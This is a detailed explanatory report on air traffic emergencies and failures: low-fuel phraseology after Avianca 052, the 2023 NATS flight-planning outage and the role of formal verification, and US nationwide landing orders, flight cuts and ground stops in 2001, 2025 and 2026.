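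Colombia's civil aviation authority argued that approach control should not have accepted an aircraft it had no room for. A refusal, it said, would have given the crew a "less ambiguous situation" and forced them to do something else. The argument explains well how the easy handover hid the problem, but refusing the flight would have been dangerous because by then it had only about 7,000 pounds of fuel and could not reach Boston.

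### "Minimum fuel" and "mayday fuel"

Pilots now have two standard phrases for reporting low fuel. ICAO introduced them in amendments that took effect on 15 November 2012, according to *ICAO changes for minimum and emergency fuel* (2012), a briefing from IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations. Both phrases refer to the final reserve, the fuel that should still be in the tanks on landing. For a jet, this is enough for 30 minutes at holding speed.

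- **"Minimum fuel"** means that the crew are committed to one airport and expect to land with little more than the final reserve. Guidance posted in a pilots' forum thread, *ICAO changes for minimum and emergency fuel*, explains that the flight should be safe as long as controllers do not change its clearance. Under UK CAA's *SERA.11012 Minimum Fuel and Fuel Emergency*, the controller must tell the pilot as soon as practicable about any expected delay, or that there is none. The rule does not require the controller to move the flight up the queue.
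- **"Mayday, mayday, mayday, fuel"** is compulsory when the crew calculate that they will land with less than the final reserve even at the nearest safe airport, as ICAO's wording in SKYbrary's *Fuel* specifies. The call declares an emergency. A procedure posted in another forum thread, *new section in the emergency procedures ICAO*, gives the aircraft priority over other traffic in the landing sequence.

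Some national and regional rules took longer to change. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA (2013), noted that European operating rules did not yet require pilots to make either declaration, but advised airlines to adopt both anyway.

According to Avianca 052's flight plan, half an hour of holding would burn 4,800 pounds of fuel. The flight left the CAMRN holding fix with about 7,000 pounds and had about 1,500 when it reached the missed approach 36 minutes later. With routine handling, it would therefore have landed with far less than its final reserve, the fuel for half an hour of holding. Under today's rules, the crew should have called mayday before leaving the hold.

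### Would better phrases have been enough?

The new phrases remove an ambiguity. Crews today use a set procedure to choose the words and a calculation to determine when to say them, so they don't have to decide how worried they are. A first officer who had learned "mayday fuel" as a drill might well have said it at CAMRN, where it could still have saved the flight.

But Hart's objection is hard to answer, because the captain did choose the right word. He told the first officer to declare an emergency, and the first officer told controllers something else. The term "minimum fuel" was also not completely new in 2012. Avianca's route manual already instructed pilots to advise controllers of "minimum fuel status" and warned that this did not imply a need for priority. The crew did not use that phrase either.

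Experience since 2012 also suggests that standard phrases are not enough. Transport Malta's *In Flight Fuel Management* (2018) cites reports to EASA showing that pilots and controllers had "frequently misunderstood and misused" the minimum fuel declaration. In November 2016, LaMia Flight 2933 ran out of fuel near Medellín and crashed, killing 71 of the 77 people aboard. This evidence does not show how many accidents the phrases have prevented, because crews that declare in time usually land safely and attract little attention.

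A more robust safeguard is for the controller to work out whether a flight is in an emergency. Within a month of the accident, the NTSB urged the FAA to brief all controllers on the need to question unclear messages that might signal an emergency. It later suggested defining "emergency low fuel" as 20 minutes of fuel remaining. A number is harder to misunderstand than "priority", and a controller can ask for it even if the pilot has not declared an emergency. If the approach controller had asked at 21:26 how many minutes of fuel remained, the correct answer would have been about six, probably too few to save the flight. At CAMRN, it would have been about 46, enough for a direct approach but not for a routine one followed by a second attempt.

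## The UK flight-planning failure of 28 August 2023

On 28 August 2023, one valid flight plan caused a nationwide failure at NATS, the company that runs air traffic control over the UK. It shut down the program that prepares flight plans for controllers, and then its backup. NATS engineers could have removed the cause in minutes if they had known what it was. While they searched, flow managers cut traffic to a small fraction of normal. New York's controllers had also lacked critical information in 1990, when they had the power to help Avianca 052 but did not know that it faced an emergency.

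The two main accounts are the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which an outside panel wrote for the CAA, the UK's aviation regulator, and the final report of NATS's own investigation.

### How one plan produced a contradiction

The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly, crossing the Atlantic and then UK airspace. It complied with ICAO's rules. Eurocontrol converted it to a European format and, as it routinely does, added waypoints (named points on the route) that the airline had not listed. The message that reached NATS therefore contained both the airline's short version of the route and Eurocontrol's fuller one.

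At NATS's Swanwick centre in Hampshire, a program called FPRSA-R works out which part of each route crosses UK airspace. It sends the result to the National Airspace System (NAS), which supplies the data on controllers' screens. The program looked for entry and exit points on the fuller route, but it accepted an exit point only if its name also appeared in the airline's version.

| Waypoint | Did the airline's version contain the name? | Result |
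|---|---|---|
| APSOV | Yes | Accepted as the entry point |
| SITET | No, Eurocontrol added it | Rejected as the exit point |
| ETRAT | No | Rejected as the exit point |
| DVL (Deauville, France) | Yes, but for Devil's Lake, North Dakota | Accepted as the exit point |

The program matched waypoints by name, so it treated the two called DVL as the same point. It therefore placed the flight's exit from UK airspace over North Dakota in the airline's version of the flight plan, well before the entry point on the route.

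In simplified form, let $f_1, f_2, \ldots, f_n$ be the names in the airline's version, in order, and let the flight enter UK airspace at $f_i$. A candidate exit point $b$ should have satisfied

$$b = f_k \quad\text{for some } k > i.$$

The program checked that $b$ matched some $f_k$, but not that $k>i$. If it had checked both, it would have rejected DVL and kept searching.

Over 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a name with another, but the failure also required a specific route and flight plan. The route had to include two waypoints with the same name, one on each side of UK airspace, with the second close to the exit. The airline's flight plan had to list the first but neither the second nor the real exit point. The same flight had operated before, but its exact track varied from day to day and had never produced this combination.

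### Two computers running one program

FPRSA-R treated the impossible route as a critical error, disconnected itself from NAS and went into maintenance mode. NATS intended this response to keep corrupt data from reaching controllers, because a controller with a wrong route on the screen could clear another aircraft into the flight's path.

The backup computer then took over and received the same plan. It had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, but it ran the same software, so it made the same match and shut down as well. Both computers had stopped within 20 seconds.

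A second computer protects against faults that affect one machine at a time. Let $h$ be the chance that one computer's hardware fails in a given hour, and $s$ the chance that a plan arrives which the shared software can't process. If hardware failures are independent, the chance of losing both computers is roughly

$$h^2 + s.$$

If $h$ is one in 10,000 (an invented figure), the backup cuts the hardware risk to one in 100 million, but it leaves $s$ unchanged. Running different software on the backup could reduce $s$. NATS does this for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but considers it very expensive. Neither NATS nor the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, knew of any air traffic control provider that did it for flight plans.

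A simpler safeguard would have been to keep the backup from receiving a plan that had just stopped the main computer. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have included this. The panel also thought the system should have quarantined the plan.

NATS and the manufacturer objected to quarantine because removing a plan could corrupt later updates to the same flight, and because the software couldn't tell whether one plan or many were faulty. These are weak reasons to have no quarantine, though they do show that one would need careful design. The program could have set one plan aside, alerted staff, and shut down only if several more plans failed soon afterwards. Flight data normally reaches NAS four hours before a controller needs it, so staff would have had time to enter a single flight by hand.

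In June 2024, NATS tested the original 2018 software and found that it would have sent the plan to staff and continued processing the others. That version also lacked the condition $k>i$, but it had a separate check for nonsensical results. According to an addendum to the CAA review, Frequentis Comsoft substantially rewrote the software in 2021 to accommodate an airspace change, and the new version did not include the check. NATS had not known that the check existed.

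The addendum also makes the failure look less exceptional. FPRSA-R had processed more than 15 million plans since September 2018 without this happening, and iTnews' *Duplicate waypoint name caused UK air traffic outage* described the plan as "one-in-15-million". But the version that failed had handled only the plans filed since the 2021 rewrite. Even a one-in-15-million event would occur about once every five years at the system's average rate of about 8,300 plans a day.

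### Buying safety with delay

At busy times, FPRSA-R processes about 800 plans an hour, while staff can enter about 60 by hand. Swanwick had seven terminals for manual entry, but a single printer produced all the incoming plans, in a different format that slowed the typing. Staff at NATS's other centre, at Prestwick in Scotland, had terminals but no training in entering complete plans.

Controllers still had data at first, because NAS stores flight data for the next four hours. That data went out of date as flights changed their routes, levels and departure times. Staff updated flights already in the air first, which left less time for new plans. NATS judged that after about two hours there would be too many changes to keep up with. Flow managers also had to act well before the stored data ran out, while the flights they wanted to delay were still on the ground.

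| Time | Repair | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both computers shut down | Staff start entering plans by hand |
| 09:06 | On-site engineers call a specialist at home | |
| 10:00 | | Managers agree which limits to impose if the fault continues |
| 10:12 | The specialist agrees to come in | |
| 10:43 | | NATS tells Eurocontrol that it needs restrictions |
| 11:00 | | Limit of 360 flights an hour |
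| 11:47 | The specialist arrives | |
| 11:53 | NATS contacts its design expert | |
| 12:30 | | Limit of 60 flights an hour |
| 12:39 | NATS calls the manufacturer | |
| 12:58 | Staff start to isolate the plan | |
| 13:00 | | Limit of 30 flights an hour |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes | |
| 15:24–18:03 | | Managers ease and then lift the limits |

The first limit was about 75% of expected demand, and the last was about 6%, assuming demand had stayed the same. The last limit was lower than the manual entry rate because staff also had to deal with a growing number of messages about aircraft already approaching UK airspace. Managers had considered local restrictions instead, but thought the number needed would make them extremely difficult to apply and monitor.

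The limits covered only departures from Europe and neighbouring regions, so they mainly affected short flights. Aircraft from America and Asia kept arriving, and controllers had to accept them.

Flow managers eased the limits by exempting individual flights. They kept a list of aircraft that were ready to leave, compared it with controllers' workload, and released flights when they could. NATS counted 365 exemptions while the UK-wide restrictions were in force. That is a large number compared with the roughly 660 flights that the limits would have allowed by 16:09 if the last one had stayed in place, although the CAA review calls exemptions "very much the exception".

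NATS checked its radar data and safety reports and found no safety incidents caused by the failure. This is good evidence that the restrictions were strict enough, but it does not show whether looser ones would also have been safe.

The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, 95,000 waited more than three hours, and at least 300,000 more had shorter delays. According to iTnews, airlines cancelled more than 1,500 flights. The panel estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million, of which airlines bore about £65 million. NATS expected to pay a penalty of about £1.8 million for missing its performance targets.

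Airlines had to decide what to cancel without knowing how long the restrictions would last. By 12:30, Gatwick was asking them to cancel 80% of flights. At 12:45, Heathrow's capacity team asked them to cancel UK, Irish and European flights until 18:00. The system recovered that afternoon, but by then airlines had cancelled so many flights that capacity went unused. At 20:30, Gatwick expected four arrivals an hour instead of about 20.

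Airlines and airports told the panel that an earlier warning would have helped them prepare. Some had first heard of the failure from the news. NATS worried that warnings about faults it might soon fix could cause more disruption than they prevented. This concern is reasonable, but NATS's performance targets were a poor guide to disruption. They measured minutes of air traffic delay but not cancellations, so a flight could drop out of the figures when the airline cancelled it.

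### Why diagnosis took four hours

FPRSA-R receives plans from a message switch called AMS-UK, which keeps each plan in a "pending" queue until FPRSA-R acknowledges it. FPRSA-R shut down before acknowledging the Los Angeles plan, so the plan stayed at the front of the queue.

Following the standard procedure, staff set up a separate "pause" queue to hold back new messages. The switch still resent the same plan every time the connection returned, but staff thought it was sending nothing to FPRSA-R. When the program kept failing after restarts, they wrongly ruled out a single bad plan and looked for a more complex fault. In Endsley's terms, the engineers perceived the failure immediately but did not comprehend it.

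NATS has four levels of engineering support, and it called on them largely one after another. Engineers on site know 50 to 60 systems in broad terms. The specialists above them each cover about five systems, and on the bank holiday the relevant specialist was on call at home. He had to come to Swanwick to restart the hardware, and arrived an hour and 35 minutes after agreeing to come. NATS next called on the design expert, and then on the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, which had built both the switch and FPRSA-R and understood how they worked together. Within 20 minutes of the call, the manufacturer's engineers told staff to move the pending messages into a separate queue.

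NATS calculates that without the specialist's journey, staff would have reached a solution at about 11:23, too late to avoid the first restrictions. NATS still assumes here that it would have gone through the levels in turn. If it had instead called the manufacturer at 10:12, when remote fixes had run out, and every later step had taken as long as it did, staff would have isolated the plan at about 10:31. They would have restored automatic processing at about noon, before the cut to 60 flights an hour. The time saved might have been smaller, because the engineers' earlier work helped the manufacturer rule out several causes.

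Other problems added to the delay. Nobody was in charge of the whole incident, and the engineering team discussed calling for more help but put it off while they worked on the technical details. The staff also lacked a clear diagram of how the systems connected. After they had isolated the plan, a password problem contributed to a 26-minute delay in restarting FPRSA-R.

### Where a specification can fail

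Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a program does what its specification requires, from validation, which checks whether the specification describes what people need.

| How a specification can fail | What happened at NATS | Does the case show it? |
|---|---|---|
| An input is legal, but nobody foresaw it | The plan met ICAO's rules. NATS had foreseen duplicate names, but not this combination. | Partly |
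| The program meets the specification, but the specification is wrong | The route search broke NATS's design guide, but the shutdown worked as intended. | Only for the shutdown |
| Each part works as designed, but the parts fail together | The switch kept resending the plan, and FPRSA-R kept shutting down. | Yes |
| The safe response to one fault is costly when repeated | The first shutdown brought in the backup. The second ended automatic processing. | Yes |

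The fault in the route search was mainly a failure of verification. NATS had given the manufacturer a guide that covered duplicate waypoints, but the programmers found the logic more complex than expected and missed the part about duplicates. Testing did not reveal the omission.

The shutdown protected controllers from bad data, but the designers accepted that one flight plan could also deprive controllers of data about every other flight. Staff then had to maintain manually some of the safety that the shutdown was meant to protect.

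### What formal methods secure

Formal methods use mathematics to state what a program must do and to prove that it does so. NATS already relies on them for iFACTS, a set of tools for controllers at Swanwick. According to Chapman's *Going Large with Formal Methods on iFACTS*, the tools predict aircraft paths, detect possible conflicts and manage electronic flight strips, the records controllers keep on each flight. Barnes and Wallenburg (2018) present iFACTS as an example of large-scale formal specification.

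The iFACTS code is written in SPARK, a restricted form of the programming language Ada. As Marché and Kanig explain, programmers can attach a contract to each procedure, with a precondition that must be true before the procedure runs and a postcondition that the procedure guarantees afterwards. Software then generates logical statements, called verification conditions, and helps to prove them. AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, reports that iFACTS has over 200,000 lines of SPARK, which generate more than 120,000 conditions for proving that the code is free of exceptions (errors such as dividing by zero).

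A proof can cover every input that satisfies the precondition, not just the inputs that someone tries in a test. Suppose a flight plan has 100 yes-or-no features, and a fault appears only when six particular features occur together. Testers can't try all of the roughly 1.2 billion ways to choose six features from 100, but a proof doesn't require anyone to guess which six cause the fault.

For the UK route search, a contract might have looked like this:

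- **Precondition:** the plan is valid, and the flight enters UK airspace at $f_i$.
- **Postcondition:** the program either returns an exit point $f_k$ with $k>i$, or sends the plan to staff.

The faulty search accepted any match, so an attempt to prove that $k>i$ would have failed. That failure would have alerted the programmers to the missing condition years before the Los Angeles plan arrived.

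Proving only that the software was free of exceptions might not have prevented the failure. FPRSA-R appears to have shut down deliberately after detecting an impossible route, and such a proof would not rule out a programmed shutdown.

Engineers can also apply proof to the specification before anyone writes the code. *The Value of Verification*, by King, Hammond and colleagues, describes an earlier safety-critical system whose developers carried out about 150 proofs, filling 500 pages, on a specification in the mathematical notation Z. The developers also carried out proofs on the SPARK code.

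### Would a more complete specification have been enough?

NATS acknowledges that the detailed steps in its guide were "not fully formalised as requirements". Making each step a separate requirement may well have prevented this failure, because the manufacturer would have had to account for each one and testers would have had a reason to check it.

NATS and Frequentis Comsoft maintain that safety checks could not reasonably have identified the circumstances in advance. That is plausible for the full combination of conditions, but a reviewer comparing the code with the guide only needed to notice that a step was missing. The panel had expected the two companies to confirm that the code matched the design.

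More detail alone would not have been enough, because the guide already covered duplicate names and the code still left them out. A specification can also contain a false assumption. If the precondition above had included "no two waypoints share a name", the faulty search might have passed its proof. The proof would have been correct but would not have applied to the Los Angeles plan.

The loop between the switch and FPRSA-R is harder to prevent this way. Contracts for each system might have been complete and still missed it, because neither system broke its own rules. Someone would have had to write a requirement for the pair, such as:

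*Every plan that the program can process reaches NAS, whatever other plans are in the queue.*

Engineers could try to prove this, but people would first have to decide that they want it and specify how to balance safety against resilience, the ability to keep a service running through a major fault. NATS considered it safer to stop everything than to set one plan aside. The CAA chose which system changes to audit mainly on safety grounds, and audited none of the upgrades to FPRSA-R. Both decisions look defensible on safety alone, since the failure caused no safety incidents. But the panel questioned whether the overwhelming priority given to safety had held back progress on resilience.

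### Repairs and recommendations

Immediately after the failure, NATS installed filters in the message switch to block similar plans. It corrected FPRSA-R on the night of 18–19 September 2023. It also changed the login procedure and, that December, published updated instructions on FPRSA-R and the switch. Its investigators recommended reviewing whether one person should oversee each incident, setting clear criteria for calling a manufacturer, and creating a single list of suppliers' emergency contacts.

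The panel made 34 recommendations. Several would give people more time or better information when automation fails:

- NATS should look for ways to keep more airspace capacity available before it has to restrict flights.
- It should match on-site engineering cover to traffic, since it had based its rosters on planned maintenance.
- It should review its software checks, and explain which systems have backups with different software.
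- It should warn airlines and airports earlier.
- The whole industry should rehearse major failures regularly.
- The CAA should consider the effect on capacity when it chooses systems to audit, and look for ways to count cancellations in NATS's performance targets.

Many of the others concern passengers' rights and care.

NATS estimated that keeping specialists on site at all times would require 102 more engineers and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. A failure like this every five years would cost an average of £15 million to £20 million a year, but faster diagnosis would prevent only part of that. The panel therefore saw a better case for extra cover in summer and at other busy times. It also accepted that NATS should not hire about 200 people to enter flight plans by hand. They would cost £10.75 million a year, provide only 80% of FPRSA-R's capacity and, in NATS's view, make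 too many errors.

The two reports record which repairs NATS had finished by 2024, but not how many of the 34 recommendations had taken effect by 2026. The panel asked the CAA to monitor all 34. NATS planned to replace both FPRSA-R and NAS in 2030, 15 years after an earlier target, so on that timetable both are still in service in 2026. The CAA review warned that effectively all the staff with the expertise to maintain them would have retired by 2030.

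## Nationwide orders to land, cut or stop flights: 2001, 2025 and 2026

NATS could cut UK traffic in steps because its stored flight data gave managers a few hours to act. American officials have restricted flights nationwide in three ways. On 11 September 2001 they ordered every aircraft to land. In November 2025 they made airlines cancel a percentage of their flights, and on 13 November 2026 they stopped departures for nearly five hours.

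| | September 2001 | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Hijackers were flying airliners into buildings | Too many controllers were absent | Controllers were losing radio and radar data |
| What officials did not know | How many more aircraft had hijackers aboard | How close the system was to an accident | The cause, and which centre would lose data next |
| Who decided | The Command Center's national operations manager, though the transportation secretary also claimed the decision | The transportation secretary and the head of the FAA | The transportation secretary or the Command Center, depending on the account |
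| Speed | About 40 minutes from the second crash to the landing order | Five weeks into a government shutdown, with under two days' notice | Probably less than half an hour |
| Return to normal | After two days, with new security rules | In steps over five days | All restrictions lifted at once, but airlines took days to recover |

### Landing every aircraft, 11 September 2001

The 9/11 Commission, an independent inquiry set up by Congress and the president, reconstructed the morning of 11 September 2001 in its final report (2004). Hijackers flew American Airlines Flight 11 into the north tower of the World Trade Center at 8:46 and United Airlines Flight 175 into the south tower at 9:03. Meanwhile, staff at Boston's en route centre replayed a radio transmission from Flight 11 in which a hijacker said, "We have some planes." The plural suggested that more than one aircraft might have been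 hijacked.

Local managers acted first. Within minutes of the second crash, Boston's centre stopped departures from the airports in its area, and New York's centre closed its airspace to all traffic. At the Command Center, then in Herndon, Virginia, a manager asked FAA headquarters whether it wanted a nationwide ground stop. Executives were still discussing the question when the Command Center ordered the stop at 9:25.

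The ground stop kept more aircraft from taking off but did not apply to those already flying. At 9:42, the Command Center learned from news reports that an aircraft had hit the Pentagon. Its national operations manager, Ben Sliney, on his first day in the job, then ordered all FAA facilities to tell every aircraft to land at the nearest airport. According to the Commission, about 4,500 commercial and private aircraft soon landed without incident.

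Norman Mineta, then transportation secretary, told the Commission in 2003 that he had given the final order at about 9:45. The Commission's report credits Sliney with the order. Both men may be describing their own part honestly, since a secretary can confirm an order already on its way to controllers, but the aircraft would have started to descend even if Mineta had not been on the telephone.

#### How controllers did it without a plan

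Sliney's order did not list airports or specify a landing sequence. Controllers had to find each aircraft a runway that was long enough and had room, then persuade a crew who might not know about the attacks to go there.

This worked largely because the order left the details to controllers, each of whom was already talking to a handful of aircraft and could see them on radar. If picking an airport for each aircraft took two minutes, one person would have needed 150 hours to do it for all 4,500. Split among 450 controllers (an invented number), the job comes to ten aircraft and 20 minutes each. Canada helped by accepting more than 200 flights that were crossing the oceans.

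SCATANA, a Cold War plan for clearing the skies, let the military take control of civil air traffic if another country attacked. Sliney acted without it. In 2006 the government replaced it with ESCAT, which sets out who may restrict traffic in an air defence emergency and in what order different kinds of flight get permission to operate. With such a plan, controllers would have less to improvise, but someone still has to decide that the emergency has begun.

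#### Would a rule have worked?

Anyone writing rules before the morning of September 11, 2001 is unlikely to have written the right one. The obvious rule, to land every flight after a hijacking, would have closed American airspace repeatedly in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when hijackings were common and the hijackers usually wanted to go somewhere or negotiate. The procedures in force in 2001 still assumed that kind of hijacking, and the 9/11 Commission found them unsuited in every respect to what happened.

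Even a rule triggered by two simultaneous hijackings would have depended on reliable reports of them. Sliney had to act on a pattern he could not confirm. Controllers lost track of American Airlines Flight 77 before it hit the Pentagon, and they wrongly suspected that Delta Air Lines Flight 1989 had been hijacked.

A mistaken order to land would still have carried some risk, from thousands of unplanned landings and the loss of routine medical and cargo flights. But if the danger had turned out to be over, officials could have let the aircraft leave again that afternoon. Most of the economic cost came from the separate decision to keep the airspace closed. Mineta let airlines resume flights on 13 September, about 49 hours after the landing order, at airports that had met new security requirements. Congress later provided up to $5 billion to compensate airlines for the shutdown and for the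 business they lost after the attacks.

### Cutting flights by percentage, November 2025

The second case developed much more slowly. The US government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025 because Congress had not passed a budget, and about 13,000 controllers had to work without pay. By early November, 20% to 40% of controllers were absent nationally, with higher rates at some major hubs, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *What happened the last time the FAA grounded all departing flights* (2026).

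On 5 November, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy and FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford announced that airlines would have to cut flights at 40 busy airports. The FAA's emergency order took effect two days later and raised the cut in steps. The last column shows the estimated reduction, for each cut, in the number of pairs of aircraft that could come into conflict.

| From | Planned cut | Actual requirement | Fewer possible pairs |
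|---|---|---|---|
| 7 November | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| 11 November | 6% | 6% | 12% |
| 13 November | 8% | 6% | 12% |
| 14 November | 10% | 6% | 12% |
| 15 November | 10% | 3% | 6% |
| 17 November | 10% | None | None |

The estimate assumes that any flight could meet any other, so the number of pairs rises with the square of the traffic. If $c$ is the share of flights removed, the reduction is

$$1-(1-c)^2.$$

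A 10% cut would therefore have removed 19% of the pairs. Real traffic is less evenly mixed, but because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of flights, a modest cut can reduce controllers' workload by a larger percentage than it reduces flights. Even so, the cut was much smaller than the share of controllers who were absent. The FAA also continued to delay flights at individual facilities that were short of staff.

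The order required airlines to cancel flights scheduled between 06:00 and 22:00, whereas a ground delay programme gives flights later slots. Airlines could face a penalty of up to $75,000 for each flight above the limit. They chose which flights to cancel and could keep the ones with the most passengers or connections. International flights were initially exempt.

#### The data behind the cuts

The FAA's main metric was the "staffing trigger", a report from a facility that it had too few controllers and might need to slow traffic. The number of triggers reached a record 81 on 8 November. After Congress ended the shutdown, there were six on 14 November, eight on 15 November and one on 16 November. The FAA ended the order the next morning.

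Duffy also cited safety data but did not publish the figures. He said that more aircraft were getting too close together, runway incursions (aircraft or vehicles on a runway without permission) had increased and pilots were complaining about controllers' responses. Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transport committee, called on the FAA to share its risk assessment and data with Congress immediately. Other Democrats suspected that the administration was using the cuts to pressure them in the budget dispute.

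The critics had a good case about the percentages. The staffing figures are strong evidence that the FAA needed less traffic somewhere, but they don't explain why it chose 10%, or why Phoenix should cut by the same percentage as Newark. Flow managers normally cut traffic where the shortage is. The FAA could reply that a shortage in one centre affects flights from dozens of airports, that absences changed from day to day, and that airlines couldn't rebuild their schedules every night. Those reasons support a simple, uniform cut but don't explain its size.

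The timing is better supported. Bedford argued that the FAA should act on early signs of trouble instead of waiting for an accident. Controllers who have gone weeks without pay are likely to be tired and distracted even when they come to work, and absence counts don't measure this.

#### A case for a written rule

This decision would have been the easiest of the three to write down in advance as a rule. Officials had weeks to prepare and a daily count of staffing triggers. They could have published a table linking that count to a cut in traffic, with a separate condition for each region. Airlines would have known what to expect, and critics could have checked whether the FAA was applying the same standard every day.

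One drawback of publishing the threshold is that anyone who wanted to pressure Congress during a political dispute would know how many absences it takes to cancel flights. A rule that followed the daily count too closely could also have moved from 4% to 10% and back within a week, while airlines were still rebooking passengers from the first change.

A mistaken cut of 4% or 6% costs much less per hour than a full stop, and officials can reverse it within a day. But it is harder to recognise as a mistake, because if no accident happens, supporters can credit the cut and critics can call it unnecessary. The FAA's order lasted ten days, during which airlines cancelled thousands of flights, some because of weather and local staff shortages. Some airlines seem not to have fully obeyed the order, since the FAA said when it ended it that it was reviewing reports of non-compliance.

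### Stopping departures, 13 November 2026

A year later, the FAA had no such time to prepare. On the afternoon of Friday 13 November 2026, controllers across the United States began to lose radio contact and radar data intermittently. According to an FAA statement carried in Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), some frequencies and radar feeds kept working, but the failures affected 17 of the agency's 22 en route centres and several approach and departure facilities.

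The FAA stopped departures nationwide at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and let them resume at 8:15 p.m. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began, and all of them landed safely. Medical, police and military flights continued.

Unlike Sliney in 2001, controllers did not tell those 3,500 aircraft to land at the nearest airport. That would have required thousands of extra radio instructions while the radios were unreliable. Pilots already have procedures for losing contact, based on their cleared route and altitude. The collision warning equipment on board was unaffected, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two HPE Juniper network routers grounded all US flights on Friday*. Keeping new aircraft on the ground gave controllers less to do and left room for the ones already flying.

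#### How one installation spread

The trouble began with a telecommunications upgrade. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's network, was replacing copper lines with fibre-optic ones and installing new routers, which direct data between parts of a network. The routers came from Juniper, which belongs to Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE).

Bedford gave the fullest account to a House subcommittee on 1 December, which FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes at length:

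1. On 21 October, an L3Harris technician tried to install a router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and failed.
2. He came back on 13 November, not knowing that the main fibre-optic line had a fault. The fault kept the router from configuring itself properly.
3. He forced the installation through.
4. The router then sent traffic over a backup copper line and set off a flood of messages across the network.
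5. The flood reached the en route centres, where controllers saw it as unstable radio and radar.

The FAA measured about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, or 200 to 250 a second. That was too many for its older equipment, which uses a technique called time-division multiplexing to carry voice and radar data over mostly copper lines. A modern network could handle that rate easily.

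Duffy described the fault to senators as a "loop of data", according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). A simple model shows why loops are dangerous. Suppose that each message causes $b$ more in the next round. After $t$ rounds, $N_0$ original messages have become

$$N_t = N_0\,b^t.$$

The traffic dies away if $b$ is below 1, but if $b$ is 2, one message becomes 1,024 after ten rounds. The model ignores limits in the real network, and none of the companies has published a growth rate, but the model shows how one remote radio site could disturb centres a thousand miles away. The router might have caused no trouble if each message had stopped after one hop.

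L3Harris eventually blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where investigators had also found excess traffic. The network stabilised, and the FAA then turned off the broadcast function on the routers where the problem began and on about 60 similar ones.

#### What is settled and what is not

By early December, nobody seriously disputed that a flood of messages had overwhelmed the network, that the flood was connected with the work in El Dorado, or that blocking the two sites ended it. The FAA had found no sign of a cyberattack and had ruled out its SMART system, which does not feed the equipment controllers use. The parties disagreed about why the router flooded the network.

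| Party | Explanation | Its stake in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bedford, for the FAA | A bad installation on a faulty line, which exposed a flaw in the network's design | The FAA oversees the contractor and wants money for a new network |
| Duffy | L3Harris configured and placed the router wrongly and monitored the network badly; the router itself was sound | His department shares responsibility for that oversight |
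| L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible, and the change from copper to fibre made this worse | It chose, installed and monitored the equipment |
| HPE | The router worked as the installer had configured it | It makes the Juniper router |
| Cisco | L3Harris enabled a broadcast feature at the edge of the network that belongs at its centre | It makes the routers that the flood overwhelmed |

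Cisco's view comes from an internal analysis that The Wall Street Journal obtained. The Journal's article, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, also reports that Duffy and Cisco both considered the two kinds of router compatible if properly integrated.

These explanations overlap more than the companies' statements suggest. Two routers can be incompatible in one configuration and work well together in another, so L3Harris could be right that the routers clashed and still be responsible for the clash. The fibre fault could be the reason the clash appeared on 13 November and not earlier. A test of the same routers, with the same settings, on a sound line would distinguish between the explanations. If the network still flooded, the line fault was incidental. None of the published accounts describes such a test.

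L3Harris said on 30 November that it had asked "the router manufacturer" for a software change, but Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) relays a statement from HPE that it had received no such request. According to the Journal's sources, L3Harris had asked Cisco, which would explain the apparent contradiction.

Other disputes remain open:

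- **The logs.** Duffy told senators on 2 December that L3Harris had refused to hand over its network records. L3Harris replied that FAA officials had been reading them at its headquarters since 14 November, as MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports. Both statements could be true if officials could look at the records but not take copies.
- **Amarillo.** L3Harris's explanation mentions neither site, as Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, points out. Bedford's account explains El Dorado but leaves open why Amarillo also produced excess traffic.
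- **Old or new equipment.** On the night of the stop, Duffy said that no newly upgraded technology had been involved, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What caused the national ground stop?* (2026). The next day he linked the failure to the change from copper to fibre. The old network was what gave way, but work on its replacement set off the flood.

Duffy asked his department's inspector general on 2 December to investigate L3Harris and audit the FAA's oversight of the company. The Journal's article from later that week contains the latest findings, which are still preliminary.

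The most useful finding for future failures may be Cisco's conclusion that L3Harris prolonged the disruption by noticing the instability late. According to the Journal's sources, an FAA employee helped trace the trouble to El Dorado hours after it began. L3Harris says its operations centre is fully staffed around the clock. In a similar incident in November 2009, a router upgrade by the company's predecessor delayed hundreds of flights, and the system meant to warn engineers of overloaded routers failed.

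#### Who made the call

Bedford told the House subcommittee that Duffy made the decision to stop traffic. But according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, he quoted Duffy as saying, "If you're not 100% that it's safe, do what you need to do." That sounds more like permission than an instruction, because it leaves FAA staff to judge whether the system is safe and decide what to do.

The notice to airlines announced a ground stop at all airports "by order of the federal aviation command center", according to WOKV's *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop*. This fits the FAA's normal chain of authority, in which the Command Center approves any stop that affects several facilities.

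Head Topics' *FAA National Operations Manager Orders Nationwide Ground Stop Due to ATC Outages* goes further and attributes the order to the Command Center's national operations manager, who holds the post Sliney held in 2001. In this version, phones kept ringing as one facility after another reported lost frequencies, and the manager decided that waiting for a diagnosis would be unsafe, although controllers in unaffected areas wanted to keep traffic moving. The account is plausible but weak, because Head Topics is a news aggregator, doesn't name the manager, and places the Command Center east of Washington when it is to the west.

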